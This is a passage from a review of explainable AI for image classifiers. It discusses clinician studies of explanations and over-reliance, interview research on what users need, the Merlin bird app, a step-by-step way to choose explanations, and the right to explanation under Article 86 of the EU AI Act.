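| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes were significantly better than typical examples when the advice was correct. The gap was largest for a rib fracture, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly with the box and 46% with the typical example. For a collapsed right lung, both groups reached 97%. These results fit the view that marking a location helps most when the abnormality is hard to find. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of diagnoses were wrong with either explanation, with no significant difference between them, but the experiment had too few cases of wrong advice to rule out a moderate difference.

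Kayser and colleagues divided their cases further, according to whether the explanation was in the less or more clinically correct half:

| | Explanation less correct | Explanation more correct |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| Advice right | Confusing | Convincing |

A sensible explanation can hide a wrong diagnosis that a poor explanation might reveal. When correct advice came with a good explanation, or wrong advice with a poor one, participants who saw both a map and text were 6.3 percentage points more accurate than those with advice alone, and 4.5 points more accurate than those with only a map. When correct advice came with a poor explanation, or wrong advice with a good one, maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points compared with advice alone. A clinician can't limit explanations to the helpful cases without already knowing whether the advice is right.

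Of the explanation formats, text alone led to the lowest accuracy when the advice was wrong. Participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a map alone. When the text was misleading, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than with no explanation. The same tendency to agree helped them when the advice was right but the text was poor, which may be why the overall averages look so similar.

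Explanations of skin lesion classifications may also encourage over-reliance, but the evidence is weaker. Clinicians agreed with the classifier's wrong answers 63.0% of the time with advice alone and 67.9% of the time with explanations. The 95% interval for the change was −1.2 to +10.9 percentage points, which is consistent with either no effect or a large increase.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors, but their data on wrong diagnoses hardly support this. When both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the standard output, which had little or no explanation. With a list of possible diagnoses, they followed the wrong diagnosis 80.0% of the time, although listing alternatives is normal clinical practice and might be expected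 to make people more careful. These figures could depend heavily on which cases the AI got wrong, because the study had only 20 cases and the reasoning format included just four wrong diagnoses.

### Confidence, trust and time

Explanations can make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. In the skin-lesion study, explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the classifier by 18%, while accuracy hardly changed. All participants went through the stages in the same order, so some of the extra confidence may have come from practice. The final stage was also the only one that showed them how confident the classifier was.

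Trust was slightly higher when the classifier named the same signs as the clinician (correlation 0.09). Clinicians agreed about as little with one another as with the classifier. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the signs two clinicians chose for the same lesion had an average overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.27 for a clinician and the classifier. An explanation that matches one expert's reasoning will therefore often fail to match another's, so agreement with an expert is a poor test of whether an explanation is right.

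*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* reviewed seven medical imaging studies and found that explanations increased trust in four of them. More trust is useful only if it is mainly trust in correct outputs, which a rise in average trust doesn't show. Preferences are no better a guide to which explanations help. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study ranked text first and saliency maps last, below advice without an explanation. They also thought the system with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier produced the advice for both. Physicians in the box experiment rated boxes and typical examples about equally useful, even though boxes led to better diagnoses when the advice was correct.

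Explanations also take time to read. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray with advice alone, 39.6 with a saliency map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. The extra seven seconds for both would add almost 12 minutes to a list of 100 X-rays.

Physicians took about 19 seconds to consider correct advice when it was explained with boxes, compared with 23 seconds when it was explained with typical examples. Part of the reason may be that they checked the advice less. With boxes, they more often agreed quickly, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

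## Choosing an explanation for a given user and task

In experiments, no kind of explanation has worked best for every person and task, and clinicians sometimes did worse with one than with a classifier's advice alone. Anyone who adds explanations to a classifier therefore has to choose them for a particular decision. This can be done in five steps:

1. Name the user and the decision. "Birdwatchers" is too broad, but "a beginner who has to decide whether to record this bird as species A" is specific enough.
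2. Write down the question that this person needs answered in order to decide.
3. Find the least detailed explanation that answers the question. Extra detail takes time to read and can make a wrong output more convincing.
4. Check that the explanation is faithful, for example by changing the property it names and running the classifier again.
5. Test whether people decide better with the explanation than without it, counting right and wrong outputs separately.

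Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, similarly advise organisations to start by identifying who will use an explanation, asking those people what they need to know, and finding out what they will do with the answer. Their interviews suggest that many organisations had no clear way to decide why they wanted explanations.

### Who gets explanations now

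Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Engineers were by far the most common users of explanations, and mostly used them to check a model before release. Of the eight deployed uses listed in the paper, five served engineers, three served professionals such as loan officers and content moderators, and none served the people affected by the decisions.

Engineers at one company used heat maps while building programs to recognise drivers' facial expressions on video. They expected a smile detector to respond to the mouth, and the maps let them check this. A separate detector for raised cheeks also responded to the mouth, probably because people raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could review the maps for one video, but they found no useful way to combine maps from 100 million frames.

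Some explanations did not reach other users because they took too long to compute or could leak private data. Organisations also tended to treat experts' judgment as correct, so when an explanation disagreed with an expert, they used it to look for faults in the model and did not show it to customers. This is sensible for debugging, but if an organisation shows people only the explanations its experts agree with, it is selecting them for plausibility.

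These interviews are from 2019 or earlier, and many of the organisations belonged to one industry partnership. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) still cites the finding, alongside a study in which data scientists often over-trusted and misused explanation tools. The final test of whether an explanation improves decisions therefore applies to explanations for engineers too.

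### Turning a need into a question

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drew up a question bank, a list of things that users might ask about an AI system. It has nine categories, covering the system's data, output, performance and general logic as well as individual predictions. The researchers also listed which kinds of explanation can answer each question. These are the entries most relevant to images:

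| Question | Explanations that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Why this label? | Saliency maps, similar examples, counterfactuals |
| Why not another label? | Contrastive features, counterfactual examples |
| What change would give another label? | Contrastive features, counterfactual examples |
| What could change without affecting the label? | Similar examples, rules |

The question bank is a useful checklist, but its "why" question is too broad for images. It covers both where in the image the evidence is and what that evidence is, so a designer could choose a saliency map, which shows only where, for someone who needs to know whether the bird's colour or its mask mattered. The designer should write the question in terms of the picture, such as "What about the head made this species A?"

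The bank also served as a prompt in interviews with 20 designers and other product staff at IBM. It covered 124 of the 170 user questions that came up. Questions about individual predictions were often the most important, especially when an output was surprising, and several interviewees were frustrated that their tools answered "why" but not "why not". One described a tool that attributed a forecast of poor trouser sales to the boot cut, when users wanted to know whether a skinny cut would sell better. Another said that the right response to a late delivery depends on its cause. A manager can't do anything about the weather, but a phone call may fix a smaller problem.

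These accounts of what users want came from designers, all at one company. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few studies that had used the bank to investigate users' needs, including Kim and colleagues' study of Merlin users.

Users can also supply the questions themselves. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) collected questions from nine doctors and research nurses about a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. It recommends asking users why they would ask each question and "What would a good answer to this question look like?" The second prompt is particularly useful for image classifiers, because a user who answers "an arrow to the wing bar" needs a more specific explanation than a highlighted wing.

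Zednik adapts David Marr's three levels of analysis from cognitive science to identify which questions matter to which people. The levels cover what a system does and why, how it does it, and where in the hardware it happens. A loan applicant mostly needs answers at the first level, while an engineer repairing the system also needs the other two. This helps to rule out irrelevant detail, but it doesn't determine whether to use a saliency map or a named concept, because both can describe which features of an image affected the output.

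### Which qualities matter for which use

Two explanations that answer the same question can still differ in quality. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers to rate the importance of 12 qualities for different uses, from 1 to 5. These are some of the average ratings (only experts rated debugging):

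| Quality | Debugging | Deciding with AI advice | Learning a subject | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the system | 4.61 | 4.22 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Consistent for similar cases | 4.27 | 3.88 | 4.27 | 3.97 |
| Shows how certain the system is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.03 | 4.06 |
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 4.07 | 4.19 | 3.60 |
| Complete | 3.67 | 3.34 | 4.04 | 4.28 |

Completeness mattered much more for auditing than for making a single decision, which supports giving a decision-maker less detail. Certainty ranked highest for decisions, but an ordinary saliency map doesn't show how certain the network is. Both groups also gave high ratings to explanations that make their limitations clear, a quality researchers have rarely measured.

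Liao and colleagues conclude that users may accept somewhat less faithfulness for more clarity, for instance when they are getting to know a system. This only weakly supports skipping the faithfulness check, because faithfulness still scored 4.10 for that use, and a user who sees only a clear explanation can't tell how much faithfulness it has lost. The ratings are also opinions from small groups, and the crowd workers considered only an investment adviser, so the design of a bird app shouldn't depend on differences of a few tenths.

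### What Merlin's users said

Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 users of the Merlin bird app for about an hour each. They showed participants three of the app's real answers: a correct one, a mistake a person might also make (a marsh wren labelled "house wren"), and a mistake a person wouldn't make. Each answer came with four mock-up explanations.

| Mock-up | What participants liked | What they disliked |
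|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Quick to take in, sometimes helpful for understanding a mistake | Often just covered the bird, and didn't explain why a region mattered |
| Similar training photos | Easy to understand, and let people compare for themselves | Didn't show which features matched, and added little to the photos already in the app |
| Named concepts with scores | Described the bird by its parts, as birders do | Terms such as "long beak" were too general, and the numbers were confusing |
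| Prototypes (matched parts in boxes) | Visual, specific and similar to how birders teach | Cluttered on a small screen, with some uninteresting parts, such as feet |

Fourteen of the 20 participants named prototypes as their favourite. Heat maps had the most mixed reception. One participant, who knew a great deal about both birds and AI, understood the classifier's mistake after seeing that the heat map for the marsh wren had missed the areas that distinguish wrens, such as the white eyebrow that a house wren lacks. Another, who knew a similar amount about birds but little about AI, asked about the highlighted region, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Expertise in birds was therefore not always enough to make a heat map satisfying.

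All the participants were curious about how the app worked, but most wouldn't have gone to much trouble to find out. The exceptions were mainly people who knew a lot about AI or were unusually interested in birds. One beginner who knew little about AI preferred not to "ruin the mystique". Four people found the concept scores overwhelming, and three of them knew little about AI.

Everyone wanted practical help. Fourteen participants said they would use explanations to learn to identify birds themselves, seven to decide when to believe the app, and four to give it better photos or recordings. Eight wanted to see how confident the app was, though some of the IBM interviewees thought confidence scores were too hard to act on. One participant suggested a more usable way to show confidence: when the app couldn't identify the species, it would display a broader answer, such as "some kind of wren".

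The mock-ups limit what these reactions can show. The researchers had no access to Merlin's classifier, so they designed the explanations by hand and told participants that the explanations didn't show how the app really worked. A hand-made prototype can match a wing to a wing every time, whereas a real network may match parts that people see as unrelated. The complaint that the heat maps just covered the bird partly reflects how coarse the researchers made them. Participants also didn't use the explanations to identify anything, and some combinations of bird and AI knowledge had only one or two people. The study is good evidence about what some keen users want from an app, but not about which explanation would help them most.

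Kim and colleagues propose combining the two favourites. The app would draw boxes on the user's photo, and tapping a box would show the matching prototype with a short name, such as "white stripes across the folded wing". Scores would be optional. The researchers would also remove uninteresting prototypes, such as feet, to make the screen tidier, but if the network relies on feet, this would make the explanation less faithful.

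### The steps for a bird app

Suppose a beginner photographs the toy bird with the yellow head and dark mask, and an app labels it species A. Species B also has a yellow head but no mask. The beginner has to decide whether to record the bird as A, and asks, "What should I check to be sure it isn't B?"

A confidence score, the least detailed candidate, may prompt the beginner to be careful but doesn't show what to check. A region map marks the head, which isn't enough for someone who doesn't know that the mask separates the species. A box around the mask, labelled "dark mask, absent in species B", is enough to answer the question. The beginner doesn't need a list of every concept or a set of training photos as well.

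If a map were enough, or if the designers needed one to draw the box, they would still have to choose a method. *Saliency Cards* (2022) proposes a standard summary for each saliency method, with ten attributes grouped by how the method works, how it responds to changes in the model or data, and how people perceive the result. On a card for Grad-CAM, the designers would read that it is fast, passed the original randomisation tests, and draws coarse patches. They could rule it out here because a coarse patch can't separate the mask from the rest of the head. Cards help designers compare methods, but they can't show whether any saliency map answers the user's question.

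A simulation can rule out some candidate explanations before anyone recruits participants. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a program on the information that participants would see and measure how often it gives the right answer on new cases. They report that this identified which explanations would help people predict a model's output, debug the model, or reason about counterfactuals.

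Suppose, for example, that the program has to predict the toy bird's label without its mask. Models 1 and 2 have the same region map, so with maps alone the program will be right half the time if both models are equally common. If it is also given how much colour and mask each contribute towards each class, it can always be right. Failure of the kind seen with maps alone is a good reason to drop an explanation, unless people would bring useful knowledge that the program lacks. But people may not be able to use the information even when the program can, since Cardozo and colleagues' program found traces of spurious cues in maps where people often could not.

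The developers can check whether the labelled box is faithful by editing the mask out of many photographs. If the app works like Model 2, the label will change to B, which supports the claim that the mask determined the label. If it works like Model 1, the label will stay A because the colour is also evidence for A. In that case, the app shouldn't present the mask as the reason it chose A. It could list both the mask and the colour, or show the mask as advice from a field guide, clearly separated from any explanation of its decision.

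The field-guide option may be better for a beginner. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same data with different random starting weights, and each relied on only one of the two marks that birdwatchers use to identify the species. They argue that users who care more about the bird than the network should be told about both marks. In another experiment, 21 expert birdwatchers rated different annotations from 1 to 7. Labelled arrows got a median rating of 7 for emphasising the right areas and 6.5 for whether the experts would recommend them, while Grad-CAM maps got 3 and 2. These ratings show that the arrows gave better advice about birds, but they don't measure how faithful the Grad-CAM maps were to the network.

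Finally, the designers should test the box against the label alone, using realistic error rates. Suppose the app is right about 900 of 1,000 photographs, and beginners' decisions come out like this:

| | Label alone | Label with box |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 810 | 864 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 50 | 70 |
| Good decisions in total | 860 | 894 |

The box improves decisions overall, but it also adds 20 wrong records. That may be acceptable in a private bird list but not in a scientific database. One Merlin user worried that convincing explanations of mistakes could put bad records into the data used to improve the app.

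### A table of choices

The table applies the same reasoning to other users and tasks. The last column rates the evidence that the explanation helps with that task, which can differ from the evidence that it is faithful.

| User | Task | Question | Suitable explanation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Check for a background cue | Does the output depend on something outside the object? | Region map, confirmed by an edit | Good for visible cues that someone suspects, weak for unknown ones |
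| Developer | Repair the training data | Which property did the network learn, and from which images? | Concepts found in the network, similar or influential training images, edits of one property | Limited, mostly individual cases |
| Auditor with expert help | Find cues without a fixed location | Which changes to the image change the output? | Generated counterfactuals | Moderate, mainly one thorough audit |
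| Radiologist | Find a small abnormality | Where should I look? | Box or outline | Moderate when the advice is right, no clear protection when it is wrong |
| Clinician | Accept or reject a diagnosis | Which sign supports this diagnosis over the alternatives? | Named and located signs, with the system's certainty | Mixed, with no reliable gain in accuracy |
| Beginner | Learn to tell two species apart | What distinguishes them? | Labelled arrows or contrasting parts | Good for learning about birds, none for understanding the network |
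| App user | Decide whether to believe a label | What should I check? | Named part in a box, with the system's certainty | Weak, mostly preferences |
| App user | Take a better photograph | What should I change? | Advice on angle, light or distance | Weak, mostly requests from users |
| Affected person | Understand or contest a decision | What part did the system play, and what counted against me? | Written account of the decision and its main factors | Weak, mostly legal and philosophical arguments |

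### The right to an explanation in Article 86

The affected person in the last row may have a legal right to an explanation. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

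The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III, which include detecting cheating in exams. Diagnostic classifiers are generally high-risk because they are medical devices rather than because Annex III lists them, so a patient often can't rely on Article 86.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. However, the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so the right may have little effect before then.

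Suppose a university fails a student after a classifier flags a webcam image as cheating, and sends the student a heat map with one hand highlighted. The map leaves out the system's role, because it doesn't show whether staff reviewed the image or the flag alone decided the outcome. It may also leave out a main element of the decision, because it doesn't show whether the problem was the hand's position, an object in it or a movement. A heat map could still be useful as part of a fuller answer. For instance, if it highlighted a poster on the wall, the student would have a good reason to object.

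Article 86 doesn't name any explanation method, so it doesn't rule out a heat map as part of an answer. Other EU law may also apply. Bhatt and colleagues point to the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

### Coarse roles, changing needs and limited time

One objection to any such table is that roles are too coarse. Liao and colleagues cite Suresh and colleagues, who make this criticism and propose describing people by what they know and what they want to achieve. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* cites a study in which engineers needed different explanations depending on their background and task. The table partly addresses this problem by naming the decision each person faces, which is why the developer and the app user each appear twice. It doesn't account for differences in taste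 or experience between people doing the same task. Merlin's users disagreed about whether heat maps were intuitive, so an app may need to offer more than one format.

Users' needs also change as they use a system. In the interviews by Liao and colleagues, users mostly asked about data and output when they were starting out, and about individual predictions when something unexpected happened. One interviewee said that, as users come to trust a system, their questions go from broad to "ultra-specific". A designer can plan for this by listing separate questions for the first day, routine use and surprising outputs, and repeating the interviews after people have used the system for a while.

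The objection about time is the hardest to answer. One IBM interviewee said that doctors cared most about not having their workflow interrupted, and that each added explanation made interruptions harder to avoid. Clinicians took several seconds longer per X-ray when they had a map and text. It helps to start with the least detailed explanation and show more only when someone asks. But people are most likely to ask when an output looks odd, and they have no reason to ask when a wrong label looks right. A test of optional detail should therefore record how often people open it when the label is wrong.
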